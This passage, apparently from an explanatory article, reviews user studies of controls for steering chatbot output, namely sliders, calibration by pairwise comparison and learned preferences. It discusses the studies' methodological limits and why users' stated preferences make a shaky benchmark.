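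The calibration version produced the answers that best matched people's stated preferences, but probably not because of steering. The answers had almost no correlation with the calibrated setting, so the match more likely came from what people typed, or from chance. One man's calibration ended at −75, strongly towards budget gifts, and he then asked for diamond studs and designer brands. The procedure ended after only two or three comparisons, so the setting could be far from what a person wanted. The range starts at −100 to 100. If someone slightly prefers the budget answer twice, it narrows to between −100 and 0, then to between −100 and −50, and the software takes the midpoint, −75.

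The comparisons are uncertain because the study had 14 people and four different tasks. Bo and colleagues calculated the correlations over individual messages, but messages from the same conversation are not independent. Participants always used the ordinary chatbot first, so practice could have helped the other versions.

Although the slider gave people better control, on average they rated it about the same as the ordinary chatbot. When asked how likely they were to use each version again, six people gave the slider their highest rating, five the learning version and three the calibration version. Bo and colleagues found that each person's favorite scored significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot, but picking everyone's highest rating is bound to favor the new versions. The disagreement between participants is more informative, since some liked to set a preference directly while others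 found it easier to explain what they wanted.

### Knowing the level before seeing an answer

People often know in advance how long a text should be, because a form has a word limit or a talk has a time limit, but they are less likely to know how formal they want an email to be on a scale from 1 to 7. In the Malleable Prompting study, a participant adjusting how professional a text sounded had to "test the maximum first to find where the boundary is" before the positions in between meant anything. The repeated slider adjustments suggest that other participants also chose a setting by trying several.

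Some participants didn't know which qualities to set or how high to set them. All 12 valued the automatic suggestions. One, a non-native English speaker, said she might not know what result she wanted, and another found it much easier to revise a text than to start from nothing. However, eight of the 12 preferred an ordinary prompt for simple tasks with a clear goal, where they already knew what to ask for.

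Users and the model also need a shared idea of what the numbers on a scale mean. Bo and colleagues point out that people who rate their own taste for luxury have to guess how it compares with everyone else's. One of their participants objected that a chatbot and its user may understand the same word differently, and preferred the calibration version because it asks about examples. Another compared calibration to an eye test, in which the patient only has to say which of two lenses is better.

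Participants set the slider within an hour of stating their preferences, but the two numbers differed by 27.8 points on average. In about one case in seven, they weren't on the same side of neutral. Part of this gap may come from the chatbot, since users might move the slider further to make up for a weak effect. But many participants said that their preferences during the task differed from the ones they had reported beforehand.

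The stated preferences are therefore a doubtful standard for judging the chatbots. If someone asks for budget gifts but decides to spend more after seeing the suggestions, a chatbot that follows the new wish will seem to miss the target. A test of numeric targets has the same weakness whenever it treats the first number a person gives as the correct one. Target texts avoid this problem only because the researchers decide what the participants should want.

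The numbers users choose would be more meaningful if they saw examples first. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* proposes showing sample answers for the two ends of a slider before users choose a position. This would take extra computing and reading time, which may not be worthwhile for a quick question. The samples would also have to be generated from the user's own prompt, because the slider's range depends on the kind of text.

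Even a well-chosen level may suit only one task. ChatGPT's settings carry over to new chats, which is convenient for someone who never wants emoji, but a person who writes a condolence letter in the morning and a complaint in the afternoon will need a different level of warmth for each. In Bo and colleagues' study, one participant didn't want a request from a month ago to affect today's conversation, while another disliked starting from nothing each time because it felt like talking to a stranger.
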